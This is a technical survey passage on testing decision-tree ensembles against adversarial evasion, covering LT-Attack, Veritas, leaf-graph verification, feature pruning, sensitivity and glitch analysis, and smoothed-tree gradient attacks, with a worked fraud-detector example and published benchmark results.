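The loop published by Kantchelian and colleagues has to change a feature in every round, even if the score stays the same. If it happens to raise the count to 7, it finds the right amount in the next round. But it could also move the amount back and forth forever, so it needs a round limit.

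Allowing two changes at once would solve this example. However, 50 features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and some evasions may need more than three changes. Zaro used the exact integer program to check for such joint evasions, and the detection rates barely differed on that network traffic. The running example shows that this won't hold for every model. A one-feature search is a good quick test because any valid evasion it finds shows that the model can be evaded, but finding none is weak evidence of robustness.

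### How the leaf-tuple attack works

The trees contain information about which changes belong together. Leaf C2, for example, requires a low amount and a high count, so an attack that moves to this leaf changes both features in one step. Zhang and colleagues built their leaf-tuple attack, LT-Attack, on this idea:

1. Add random noise to the original input until the class changes. Then search along the straight line between the two inputs for an evasion closer to the original.
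2. Look up the $K$ leaves that this evasion reaches, compute the box they share, and move to the point in it that is nearest to the original.
3. List the neighbors, which are the possible leaf tuples that differ from the current one in exactly one leaf.
4. Discard the neighbors that don't evade the model.
5. If the nearest remaining neighbor is closer to the original than the current point, move there and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.

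Each step is cheap. To list the neighbors that differ in tree $t$, the attack computes the overlap of the other $K - 1$ leaf boxes and walks down tree $t$ to find the leaves that intersect it. The overlap is usually small and rules out most branches early. On MNIST, a tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves, but only about five of them gave a neighbor on average. Scoring a neighbor takes one subtraction and one addition:

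$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{old leaf}} + v_{\text{new leaf}}$$

The attack can also skip every tree whose leaf box has no edge at the current point. Suppose a neighbor contains a point closer to the original than the current point is. The new point must be closer in at least one feature. The current point is already as close as its box allows, so in that feature it lies on an edge of the box, and the new point lies beyond that edge. The edge comes from the leaf box of some tree, and that tree has to change its leaf. A neighbor differs in only one tree, so the tree that changes must have an edge at the current point.

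This saves a lot of work when the model has few features. On HIGGS, a particle-physics data set with 28 features, the model had 300 trees, but on average only 13.5 bounded the current point. The attack checked about 24 neighbors per round and stopped after about 107 rounds. On MNIST, with 784 features, 125 of the 400 relevant trees bounded the point, and the attack checked 368 neighbors in each of about 159 rounds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking the neighbors in one round takes about as much work as scoring one input with the full model.

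If two neighbors are equally close under L∞ or L1, the attack chooses the one that is closer under L2. It checks the feature with the largest change first and, if that gives an improvement, skips the rest of the round. When no neighbor is better, each feature has a 10% chance of being moved to a nearby random value. If one of 300 such attempts gives a closer evasion, the search continues from there. The search runs from 20 random starts and returns the best result. More starts give closer evasions, but the running time grows in proportion.

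### What the attack guarantees when it stops

When the attack stops, some neighbors of the final tuple may be closer to the original, but none of them evade the model. Zhang and colleagues prove that no possible combination of the leaves in these closer neighbors gives a closer evasion, even if it differs from the final tuple in many trees.

To see why, suppose there were such a combination. Each leaf it swaps in either helps the evasion or harms it. Making only the most helpful swap, or the least harmful one if none helps, brings the point closer to the original, because the collection contains only leaves that do so when swapped in alone. The resulting neighbor also still evades the model. A helpful swap moves the score further into the other class, and if every swap is harmful, a single one does less harm than the full combination, which still evades the model. The attack would therefore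 have moved to this neighbor instead of stopping.

The guarantee doesn't cover evasions that need two swaps if one of those swaps is impossible alone or brings the point no closer. This is common under L∞, where no single swap reduces the distance if two features tie for the largest change and different trees constrain them. The collection can then be empty, which makes the guarantee trivially true. The theorem also assumes that all split values for a feature are different, which rounding makes less likely. The final distance is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum.

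### Adapting the attack to valid inputs

Zhang and colleagues' published attack treats every feature as a real number. The changes in this subsection are derived from the rules on valid inputs and are not part of their method.

Before testing for overlap, the tester rounds the intervals for count features in all leaf boxes to whole numbers, as described earlier, clips every interval to its feature's hard limits, and drops leaves with no valid value. The search should not clip the boxes to the budget ε, because the attack has to start from an evasion that may lie far outside that budget.

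Pairwise overlap is still enough for whole numbers, as noted earlier, and the proof is short. Suppose a count has the ranges $[p_1, q_1], \dots, [p_K, q_K]$ in the $K$ leaves, all ends are whole numbers, and every two ranges overlap. Then

$$p = \max_k p_k \;\leq\; \min_k q_k = q$$

because $p$ and $q$ come either from the same range or from two ranges that overlap. The whole number $p$ is therefore in every range. The same argument applies to each feature separately, so all the leaf boxes share a point.

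This breaks down when a rule links several features. Suppose a record may have at most two of three flags set, and three leaves in different trees each require a different flag. Any two of the leaves share a valid input, but all three don't. The search has to test such a rule on the whole shared box. For a linear rule $\sum_j c_j x_j \leq b$ and a box with ends $p_j$ and $q_j$, the smallest possible value of the left side is

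$$\sum_{j:\,c_j > 0} c_j\, p_j \;+ \sum_{j:\,c_j < 0} c_j\, q_j$$

If this exceeds $b$, the box contains no valid input. In the running example, the rule that the amount must be at least 0.6 times the count becomes $0.6n - a \leq 0$. With amounts in whole cents, the smallest value of the left side in leaf C2 is $0.6 \times 7 - 4.19 = 0.01$, so the rule excludes the leaf. If the minimum were 0.5 times the count, the smallest value would be $3.5 - 4.19 = -0.69$, and the rule would not exclude the leaf.

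A box can pass this test for each of several rules and still contain no point that satisfies them all. A small integer program can find the nearest valid point in the box or show that there is none. That point is never closer than the box itself, so the search can sort the neighboring boxes by distance and stop solving integer programs once the next box is farther away than the closest valid evasion found so far.

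Rules that link features can also break the shortcut that ignores most trees. Suppose a total must be exactly twice a whole-number count, and a leaf requires a total of at least 3. If the original total is below 3, the nearest valid total in the leaf is 4, which isn't on the leaf's edge, so the shortcut would wrongly skip this tree. The attack should therefore check all trees when such rules apply to whole-number features. Continuous features whose interval excludes one end cause a smaller problem. The current point then lies one guard step inside the edge, so the test for bounding trees should use the stored box ends instead of the point's coordinates.

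For a categorical feature, the search can count how many of the current leaves exclude each category. A category is available if its count is zero. This avoids pairwise tests, which don't work for categories. Adding or removing a leaf changes only a few counts.

Real records of the other class are better starting points than random noise, which produces fractional counts and one-hot groups with several nonzero columns. The tester copies the values that the attacker can't change from the original record into each of these records, checks the remaining rules, and keeps the records that still evade the model. They can still be far from the closest adversarial example. When Zhang and colleagues tested RBA-Appr, an attack that considers only the boxes containing training examples, its average L∞ distance on MNIST was 0.983, about 70 times the minimum.

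### Two runs on the example detector

Suppose the attack on $a = 5$, $n = 3$ starts from the valid evasion $a = 2$, $n = 9$. This input reaches leaves A2, B2 and C2, whose shared box has an amount under 4.2 and a count from 7 to 10. The point in this box nearest the original has a count of 7 and an amount just under 4.2, at L∞ distance 4. C2 sets both of these bounds, so only tree C has to change. The other two leaves allow any amount and a count from 4 to 10, where tree C can also reach C1 or C3. Either leaf brings the score back to 0.8, so neither neighbor evades the detector. The attack stops at distance 4, which is the true minimum.

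If the count can be any real number, the same start leads to the same three leaves, but C2 now begins at 6.5. The attack stops at distance 3.5, although there is a false evasion at distance 0.5, where the count is 3.5. To reach it, the attack would have to change the leaves in trees B and C at once. Changing only tree B's leaf is impossible because B1 and C2 don't overlap, and changing only tree C's leaf undoes the evasion. The binary search along the line doesn't help either, because the detector still flags the midpoint, $a = 3.5$ and $n = 6$, so the search never tests points closer to the original. A random start with a count between 3.5 and 4.0 would lead to the false evasion.

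The distance of 3.5 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true minimum. The true minimum could be larger, because a count of 6.5 is invalid. It could also be smaller, because the attack, unlike an exact search, may miss the nearest evasion even among real-valued inputs.

The opposite attack, which tries to trigger a false alarm, shows why shared split values need special treatment. The detector correctly leaves a record with $a = 2$ and $n = 9$ unflagged, with a score of −1. The nearest flagged input has $a = 4.2$ and $n = 9$, at L∞ distance 2.2. The attack starts from $a = 8$, $n = 0$, this time without the line search, which would happen to avoid the problem.

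| Version of the attack | Where the count stops | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| count as a real number | just under 3.5 | 5.5 |
| whole numbers, one leaf at a time | 3 | 6 |
| whole numbers, shared splits crossed together | 9 | 2.2 |

With real-valued counts, the attack has to pass through the region from 3.5 to 4.0 on its way up, where the score is −1.2 and the detector raises no alarm. This region blocks the search even though it contains no valid records. With whole numbers, the region disappears and the two splits merge. Trees A and B must then change leaves at the same time, because A1 does not overlap B2 and A2 does not overlap B1. A strict one-leaf search is therefore stuck at a count of 3, while a search that lets all trees with the same split change together moves straight to a count of 9. Rounding removes false evasions, but it helps the search here only if the search also merges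 splits.

### Results on ordinary models in 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested LT-Attack on ordinary boosted models from XGBoost for nine data sets, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1. They attacked 500 test inputs per data set, or the whole test set if it was smaller, and compared the average distances with those from the exact integer program. Both methods ran on 20 threads. The table shows some of the results under L∞:

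| Data set | Features | Relevant trees | Distance relative to minimum | Attack time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 1.05 | 0.002 s | 0.084 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 1.49 | 0.222 s | 28.7 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 400 | 2.07 | 0.237 s | 375 s |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 160 | 1.14 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.036 s | 52 min |

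On the ten-digit model, the best black-box attack, Cube, found evasions at about four times the minimum distance and took 4.42 seconds. In the last three rows, the exact program's averages cover only 50 inputs because it was so slow, so the ratios in those rows are less certain than the others.

The ratio of 1.00 on HIGGS also makes the search look closer to optimal than it is. Both average distances round to 0.004, so they could differ by more than 25%. Under L1, where the printed values have more digits, the ratio was 1.23. In a separate analysis without random escapes, the median HIGGS result still differed from the optimal tuple in 23 of the 300 trees, down from 62 at the start. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a search able to change eight leaves at once could reach the optimum for about half of the inputs, but there are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose eight of 300 trees, which is too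 many to try them all.

They also compared LT-Attack with two simpler ways of defining a neighbor, again without random escapes. One moves a single feature just outside the current box. The other goes through every leaf of every tree, moves the point to the nearest position inside that leaf's box, and scores the full model again. The entries are average L2 distances and times per input:

| Data set | One feature | Leaf-tuple attack | Every leaf |
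|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.229 in 0.069 s | 0.108 in 0.105 s | 0.081 in 2.37 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.181 in 0.061 s | 0.096 in 0.224 s | 0.080 in 3.93 s |
| HIGGS | 0.011 in 0.023 s | 0.009 in 0.031 s | 0.008 in 3.17 s |

On the image data, changing one feature at a time found evasions about twice as far away as LT-Attack's. Without random escapes, trying every leaf found closer evasions than LT-Attack because it can change several trees at once, but it was 17 to 102 times slower. The escapes mattered about as much as the choice of neighbors. On MNIST, they reduced LT-Attack's average distance from 0.108 to 0.072, compared with an exact minimum of 0.043, and raised its time to 0.243 seconds. With escapes, LT-Attack found closer evasions than trying every leaf without them, in about a tenth of the time.

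The attack came closer to the minimum on random forests, where its average distance over 100 inputs per data set was at most 7% above the minimum for L2 and 17% for L∞. The exact program was also much faster on the forests. On HIGGS under L∞, it took about 21 seconds per input for the forest and 52 minutes for the boosted model, although both had 300 trees with a maximum depth of 8. Gerlach and colleagues found the opposite for their models, so a tester can't predict the solving time from the type of model alone.

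### Later comparisons

In the most direct later comparison, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) ran LT-Attack and Veritas on XGBoost models for four data sets. Veritas, published in 2021, searches for combinations of compatible leaves within a fixed L∞ budget. The two attacks succeeded equally often, but Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster. For 10,000 MNIST inputs, LT-Attack took 48 minutes and Veritas took 0.8 minutes. Two members of the team had developed Veritas.

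The two attacks solve different problems, which explains part of the gap. LT-Attack keeps reducing the distance after it has found an evasion within the budget, while Veritas looks for the input inside the budget that the model misclassifies most confidently. Veritas is therefore the better choice for checking whether an evasion exists within a given ε. The comparison doesn't cover how close the evasions are to the original inputs, so it doesn't show whether Veritas would estimate the minimum distance better. Castiglione and colleagues don't answer that question either, because they compared their 2022 attack on smoothed trees only with black-box attacks and random noise.

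## Testing many inputs against a fixed budget

Robust accuracy depends only on whether each test input has a valid evasion within the budget ε, so a tester doesn't need to find the minimum evasion distance for every input. Checking for an evasion within ε usually takes much less computation, partly because the budget rules out many leaves before the search starts.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, treat this as an optimization problem. For a flagged input and a threshold of 0, the search looks for the lowest score the attacker can reach:

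$$m_\varepsilon(x) = \min_{x' \in V,\; d(x,\,x') \leq \varepsilon} s(x')$$

If the lowest score within ε of a flagged input is above 0, the input has no evasion within ε. Otherwise, any input within ε that has that lowest score is an evasion. For an unflagged input, the search is for the highest score instead.

Their algorithm, Veritas, is much faster in practice than the integer program, which looks for the nearest evasion. Cascioli and colleagues ran both on 10,000 inputs from each of ten data sets, using XGBoost models with 50 trees. The integer program took between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours on nine data sets and hit the six-hour limit on the tenth. Veritas took between 5 seconds and 19 minutes. The two methods solve different problems with different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from each difference.

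The drawback is that each search tests only one budget. A proof at ε = 0.3 also holds for smaller budgets, and an evasion at ε = 0.4 also counts for larger ones, but testing ε = 0.35 requires another search.

### A graph of compatible leaves

In their verification paper, Chen and colleagues represent an ensemble as a graph. Each leaf is a node, and an edge connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. The cliques with one leaf per tree are exactly the possible leaf tuples, because when every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common region.

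For a fixed budget, the tester keeps only the leaves whose boxes contain an input within the budget. This is enough under L∞, because the inputs within the budget also form a box, so any clique of the remaining leaves must share a point inside it. Under L1 or L2, the search must also check the distance to the clique's shared box. For example, one leaf may require changing the amount by nearly the whole budget, and another may require changing the count by nearly the whole budget. Each is within reach alone, but no input within the budget reaches both.

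In the running example, both features have a range of 10, so ε = 0.3 on the range scale allows a change of 3 in each. From $a = 5$, $n = 3$, the attacker can reach amounts from 2 to 8 and counts from 0 to 6. Leaf C2 needs a count of at least 7 and drops out. With whole-number counts, the other six leaves form four cliques with one leaf per tree:

| Clique | Count | Amount | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
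| A1, B1, C1 | 0 to 3 | 2 to just under 4.2 | 0.8 |
| A1, B1, C3 | 0 to 3 | 4.2 to 8 | 0.8 |
| A2, B2, C1 | 4 to 6 | 2 to just under 4.2 | 0.8 |
| A2, B2, C3 | 4 to 6 | 4.2 to 8 | 0.8 |

The lowest reachable score is 0.8, which proves that the input is robust at this budget. At ε = 0.4, the count can reach 7, so C2 is reachable again and forms a fifth clique with A2 and B2. This clique's score is −1.0, so $a = 4$, $n = 7$ is an evasion.

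This evasion's distance from the original input exactly equals the budget. Cascioli and colleagues define an evasion as strictly closer than the budget, which would exclude it. Whether a distance equal to the budget is allowed hardly matters for continuous features, but it can change the result for counts, so a test report should state which rule it uses.

### How Veritas searches the graph

A model with 100 trees usually has far too many cliques to list. Veritas builds them one tree at a time and extends the most promising ones first:

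1. Start with an empty list of leaves. This list is the first search state.
2. Compute a bound for each state by adding the values of its chosen leaves to the lowest value available in each remaining tree. Only leaves that overlap the shared box of the chosen leaves are available.
3. Take the state with the lowest bound and extend it with each compatible leaf of the next tree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the state with the lowest bound has a leaf from every tree.

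For a state $S$ with leaves $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$ and shared box $B(S)$, the bound is

$$f(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} v(\ell_k) + \sum_{k=m+1}^{K} \min\{\,v(\ell) : \ell \text{ in tree } k,\; \mathrm{box}(\ell) \cap B(S) \neq \emptyset\,\}$$

where $v$ is the leaf value. The bound is optimistic for the attacker, because each remaining tree contributes its lowest available leaf even if those leaves are incompatible with each other. A real completion has to choose from the same leaves, so it can't score lower. Once a complete tuple has the lowest bound, that bound is its actual score, and no unfinished state can beat it. This is the standard A* search algorithm applied to leaves.

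The running example takes only a few steps:

| State | Bound at ε = 0.3 | Bound at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| no leaves yet | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| A2, B2 | not needed | −1.0 |
| A2, B2, C2 | out of reach | −1.0 |

At ε = 0.3, the first bound is too low because it combines leaves A2 and B1, and no whole-number count reaches both. Choosing a leaf in tree A removes this combination. Both open states then have a bound of 0.8, which completes the proof before the search examines trees B and C in detail. At ε = 0.4, the search sets A1 aside and finds the evasion directly.

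If time runs out, the lowest bound among the open states is still a valid lower limit on the score the attacker can reach. To get complete tuples early, Veritas can multiply the last sum in the formula by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which favors states that are nearly complete. Every complete tuple gives a concrete input, and its score is an upper limit on the minimum. Veritas then raises $w$ step by step and reuses the list of open states. A tester who stops the search early therefore has one of three results:

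- a lower limit above 0, which proves robustness
- an input with a score of 0 or below, which is an evasion if the real model confirms it
- neither, which leaves the input undecided

Devos and colleagues also give a guarantee for the weighted search: when maximizing, the best possible score is at most the score found divided by $w$. This holds if all leaf values are at least 0, but boosted trees usually have some negative leaves. Suppose $w = 0.5$, and a partial state has chosen leaves worth −10 and can still gain 11. This state leads to a score of 1, but its weighted bound is −10 + 0.5 × 11 = −4.5, so the search returns a complete tuple with a score of −4 first. The guarantee would then limit the best score to −8, even though a score of 1 is possible. The unweighted bound doesn't have this problem, so a proof should use it.

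Veritas can enforce the rules on valid inputs in the same way as the leaf-tuple attack. If no input in a state's shared box satisfies a required relation between features, the search can drop that state for good, because adding leaves only shrinks the box. Veritas can also handle categorical features, because it checks each new leaf against the shared box of all the leaves chosen so far.

### Merging trees instead of choosing leaves

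Chen and colleagues use the same graph but merge the trees into groups. Each group's nodes are the non-empty overlaps of its trees' leaf boxes, and each node's value is the sum of the overlapping leaves' values. Adding up the lowest node value from each group gives a lower bound on the reachable score. The method then merges the groups level by level, and the bound becomes exact when only one group is left.

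The overlaps are also boxes, so the method can compare them directly with the leaves of the next tree instead of going through all triples of leaves. With $m$ leaves in total and $d$ features, there are at most on the order of $(2m)^d$ cliques with one leaf per tree. Chen and colleagues recommend listing them all only if the model has few trees or few features. For larger models, they stop merging after a few levels and use the bound obtained so far. Ordinary ensembles remain hard to verify in the worst case, although developers can build special ones that are easy to verify.

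The benefit of a merge depends on which trees it combines. At ε = 0.3 in the running example, the three trees' lowest leaves sum to −1.2, which proves nothing. Merging A and B leaves two combinations, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, both worth 0.5. Adding 0.3 for tree C gives 0.8, which completes the proof. If the method merges A and C first, the lowest combination is A2 with C1, at −0.7. Adding −0.5 for tree B gives −1.2 again, so this merge doesn't help.

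Devos and colleagues criticize the method for this lack of guidance. They also note that it has few levels (at most seven for 100 trees if it merges in pairs) and that the work grows exponentially with each level, so it often stalls early. It can't produce an evasion until it has merged everything, whereas Veritas takes many small steps and can return an evasion along the way. For a tester, this difference seems the most important, because a bound that fails to prove robustness doesn't show that the model can be evaded.

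### Reusing earlier evasions

Each search described so far starts from scratch, even if the tester has just attacked thousands of similar inputs. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that evasions of the same model tend to change the same few features. They computed 10,000 evasions for each of two models, a digit classifier and a web-spam classifier, and fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

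Their method freezes all other features at their values in the current input. Every node that tests a frozen feature then has a known outcome, so the method removes it and connects its parent directly to the branch that the input takes. If the amount in the running example is frozen at 5, tree C shrinks to the single leaf C3. The method then passes the smaller trees to Veritas or the integer program as usual. Any evasion found on the pruned trees also works on the full model, because both give the same score to every input with those frozen values.

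Finding no evasion in the pruned trees rules out evasions that change only the selected features, but an attacker may still succeed by changing others. At ε = 0.4, the pruned example has a score of 0.8 for every count from 0 to 7, so the search finds nothing, even though the full model has an evasion at $a = 4$, $n = 7$. Cascioli and colleagues call this a false negative.

The method selects features in rounds of 100 inputs. The first round only counts how often each feature changes. The method then tries the most frequently changed 5% of features and tests whether the false-negative rate is below 25%, with 90% confidence. After a correction for repeated testing, this allows about 16 false negatives in 100 inputs. If the test fails, the method tries 10%, 20% and 30% of the features in turn. If those also fail, it uses 40% without a further test. A one-hot group should count as one feature,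 as it does in the attacks.

The "mixed" version of the method runs the full search whenever the pruned search finds nothing or times out. The time limit is one minute for the full search, but only one second for the pruned search with the integer program and 0.1 seconds with Veritas. The table shows results for some of the XGBoost models, with the speed-up relative to running the full search on all 10,000 inputs:

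| Data set | Features | Veritas, full | Pruned | Mixed | Integer program, full | Pruned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 54 | 5.3 s | 1.7× | 1.4× | 9.9 min | 3.3× | 2.1× |
| MNIST | 784 | 47.9 s | 2.5× | 2.1× | 23.9 min | 6.9× | 5.1× |
| Web spam | 254 | 18.8 s | 2.6× | 2.1× | 24.2 min | 5.7× | 3.7× |
| HIGGS | 33 | 20.4 s | 2.9× | 2.4× | 3.3 h | 4.1× | 1.8× |
| Vehicle | 101 | 19.4 min | 15.6× | 1.9× | 2.5 h | 5.9× | 3.4× |

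Across all data sets and three types of model, including forests trained to resist attack, the pruned search was on average 9 times as fast as the full search, and the mixed search was 4 times as fast. Their largest speed-ups were 36 times and 21 times, respectively. The method selected 17% of the features on average. The false-negative rate averaged 7.5% and never exceeded 17.1%.

The mixed version can lose most of the gain because the inputs that the pruned search can't settle seem to be the hard ones. On the vehicle data with Veritas, only about 14% of the inputs needed the full search, but they took almost half as long as all 10,000 had originally.

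These speed-ups also depend on how fragile the models were. When the pruned search found nothing on an XGBoost model, the full search usually found an evasion, so almost no input was robust at the chosen budgets. Every robust input needs the full search, however good the feature selection is. If 60% of the inputs are robust and the full search takes as long on them as on the average input, the mixed search can be at most about 1.7 times as fast as the full one. The mixed search is therefore most useful for models with few robust inputs.

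The mixed search doesn't change the robust accuracy as long as the full searches finish, but it distorts minimum distances because the pruned search may return an evasion that isn't the nearest one. Cascioli and colleagues tested only L∞ budgets and found no consistent gain on data sets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical ones.

### Features that can flip some input

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) tests for sensitivity by searching the whole input space for two inputs that differ only in certain chosen features but get different classes. If no such pair exists, an attacker who controls only those features can't change the class of any input, whatever the budget, so there is no need to test each record separately.

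In the running example, changing only the count can flip the classification, since $a = 4$, $n = 6$ scores 0.8 and $a = 4$, $n = 7$ scores −1.0. But no change to the count alone flips the classification of the input $a = 5$, $n = 3$.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one chosen feature and trees of depth 3. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this to trees with a single split. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a set of whole numbers add up to a target $k$. Each number becomes a yes/no feature that adds the number to the score, and the chosen feature adds either $-k - 0.5$ or $-k + 0.5$. Changing the chosen feature flips the class exactly when the selected numbers add up to $k$.

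Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, uses yes/no variables with whole-number weights. It rounds the leaf values in the direction that makes a pair easier to find, so failing to find one still proves that none exists. On a model with 80 trees, SensPB took an average of 8.3 seconds per feature, while Veritas took 346. On the three largest models, Veritas ran out of time or memory. However, Veritas had to find the pair with the largest difference in score, which can be harder than finding any pair whose scores differ by more than a given amount.

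Varshney and colleagues went back to the integer program, with one copy of its variables for each of the two inputs. This was slower than SensPB, so they added constraints that follow from the existing ones but that a solver doesn't easily derive. For example, if the path to a leaf tests none of the chosen features, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. Their tool, SViM, was about ten times as fast as earlier methods and handled models with up to 800 trees of depth 8.

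SViM can also look for pairs that resemble real data. One option favors feature values that are common in the data, and another excludes regions that contain no data. Using both reduced the average L2 distance between the pairs and the data from 0.57 to 0.17. However, finding no pairs is weaker evidence when regions are excluded, because a valid but unusual record could lie in an excluded region.

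Naik and colleagues count how many cells of the input space are sensitive, where a cell is a region between neighboring split values. In the running example, changing the count feature alone can change the class in three of the six cells, those with an amount under 4.2. Their tool, XCount, estimates the number of sensitive cells to within 10% with 90% confidence. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, while the next best method solved 721. On census data, models trained with a stronger L1 penalty had fewer sensitive cells, with almost no change in accuracy. However, XCount weights all cells equally, so thousands of sensitive cells may contain no real record.

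Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for a more specific fault called a glitch, in which a small increase in one feature changes the output sharply and a further small increase changes it back. The version of the running example that sends ties left has a glitch at a count of 4, where the score is −1.2, compared with 0.8 at both 3 and 5. The size of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points, here 2 / 2 = 1. The original version also has a glitch from 3.5 to 4.0 if counts are treated as real numbers, but no valid record can reach it.

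Their tool, Vikriti, found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased, and three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly. Chandra and colleagues also compared glitches with ordinary evasions around 2,200 test points of a public benchmark model. They found evasions near 258 points. In 35 of these cases, nearby training records also had different labels, so a change of class was to be expected. The same model had 34 glitches near the sampled points. Chandra and colleagues suspect most glitches arise where training data are scarce, as in the running example's gap between 3.5 and 4.0, but they haven't tested this.

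## Attacks that replace the missing gradient

The searches in the last two sections use the split values to move from one leaf box to another. Other attacks use methods developed for neural networks and work around the flat score, which provides no useful gradient. The smoothed-tree attack follows gradients on a smoothed copy of the model. Black-box attacks change the input and measure the output, so their success on trees depends on whether the changes are large enough to cross a split.

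### A copy of the trees with slopes

Castiglione and colleagues replace each yes/no question in a tree with a gradual one. Instead of sending the whole input left or right, a node that compares feature $j$ with the split value $\tau_i$ gives its right branch the weight

$$r_i(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{x_j - \tau_i}{T\,\sigma_j}\right)$$

and its left branch the rest, $1 - r_i(x)$. Here $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, and the temperature $T$ sets how gradual the change is. The weight of a leaf, $w_\ell(x)$, is the product of the branch weights along its path, and the smoothed score adds up all leaves instead of one per tree:

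$$\tilde s(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \;\sum_{\ell \,\in\, \text{tree } k} v_\ell\, w_\ell(x)$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the smoothed model turns back into the original one.

Take tree A of the running example, which gives +1 for a count under 3.5 and −1 otherwise, and suppose again that the count has a standard deviation of 2.5. At a count of 3, the real output is +1 and the real slope is 0. The smoothed tree gives:

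| Temperature | Weight of the right leaf | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.84 |
| 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.00 | $-1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.001 | $10^{-87}$ | 1.00 | $-10^{-84}$ |

The temperature must be high enough to give a usable slope but low enough to keep the copy close to the tree. In Castiglione and colleagues' tests, a temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, while 1 worked poorly on German Credit, a data set of loan applicants. They chose the temperature for each data set by trying several values.

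Smoothing can reveal feature changes that work only in combination. With whole-number counts, trees A and B share a split, and their smoothed outputs add up to 0.5 at every temperature. The smoothed score is therefore $0.8 - 1.8\,w_{C2}$, where $w_{C2}$ is the weight of the leaf with a low amount and a high count. If the amount has a standard deviation of 2, then at $a = 5$, $n = 3$ and a temperature of 1, the score's slope is about +0.043 in the amount and −0.046 in the count. A gradient step therefore lowers the amount and raises the count, which is the combination that a one-feature search misses. At a temperature of 0.1, both slopes shrink to about $10^{-7}$, and the input would hardly move because the published update adds the gradient itself rather than its sign.

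The smoothed model can also be wrong about which attacks succeed. At a temperature of 1, it gives the true evasion $a = 4$, $n = 7$ a score of 0.28 and still flags it, although the real score is −1.0. It can also count a failed attack as a success. If an attacker tries to trigger a false alarm from $a = 2$, $n = 9$, raising the amount to 4 lifts the smoothed score to 0.11, but the real score is still −1.0. A tester should therefore restore the feature types and run every point the search visits through the real trees, not just the points that fool the smoothed model.

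### Noise and sampled paths

Even a smoothed ensemble has nearly flat areas where the search can get stuck. Castiglione and colleagues therefore add noise to one randomly chosen feature in each step:

$$x^{(i+1)} = (1 + \xi)\,x^{(i)} + \nabla_x L\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

where the multiplication is feature by feature, and $\xi$ is a normally distributed number for the chosen feature and 0 for all others. Multiplying by $1 + \xi$ keeps the noise in proportion to the feature's value, which helps when one column holds euros and another holds years. It also means that a feature with the value 0 gets no noise at all, a drawback for flags and counts.

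Computing the exact gradient requires visiting every node of every tree. The faster version walks down each tree once, choosing each branch at random according to its weight, and estimates the gradient from the leaves $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ it reaches:

$$\nabla \tilde s(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\ell_k}\, \nabla \log w_{\ell_k}(x)$$

For tree A at a count of 3 and a temperature of 0.1, this gives a slope of −0.48 with 88% probability and −3.52 with 12% probability. The average is −0.84, which is the exact slope. A single estimate is noisy, but an ensemble sums many of them, and Castiglione and colleagues found that one path per tree was enough.

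### Accuracy left by the smoothed attack

They tested the attack on XGBoost models and on random forests with 100 trees of depth 4. They compared it with GenAttack, which searches for adversarial inputs with a genetic algorithm, and NES, which estimates a gradient from random points around the input. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack at the smallest budget, which lets every feature move by 20 percentile points. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

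| Model and data | Before attack | Smoothed trees, all paths | GenAttack | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, German Credit | 71.9% | 44.8% | 42.9% | 45.6% |
| Forest, Adult (income) | 77.6% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Forest, Breast Cancer | 95.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| XGBoost, German Credit | 75.3% | 42.3% | 25.4% | 41.5% |
| XGBoost, Adult | 85.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| XGBoost, Breast Cancer | 96.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

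Random changes within the same budget left about 44% on Adult and 85% to 90% on Breast Cancer, so the smoothed gradient contains useful information. On the forests, the version of the attack that uses all paths was more than 10 times as fast as NES and more than 100 times as fast as GenAttack, and sampling paths made it another 2 to 8 times faster. These times come from a cluster with graphics processors.

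The exception is XGBoost on German Credit, where GenAttack lowered accuracy 17 percentage points further than the smoothed attack did, without reading the trees. In a separate test of the noise step, this model's accuracy under the smoothed attack fell from 42.5% to 36.3%, still far above its accuracy under GenAttack. Accuracy varied by seven to nine percentage points between the three folds, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a tester who had run only the smoothed attack would probably have overstated the model's robustness by a wide margin. Castiglione and colleagues acknowledge that the attack isn't guaranteed to find every weakness.

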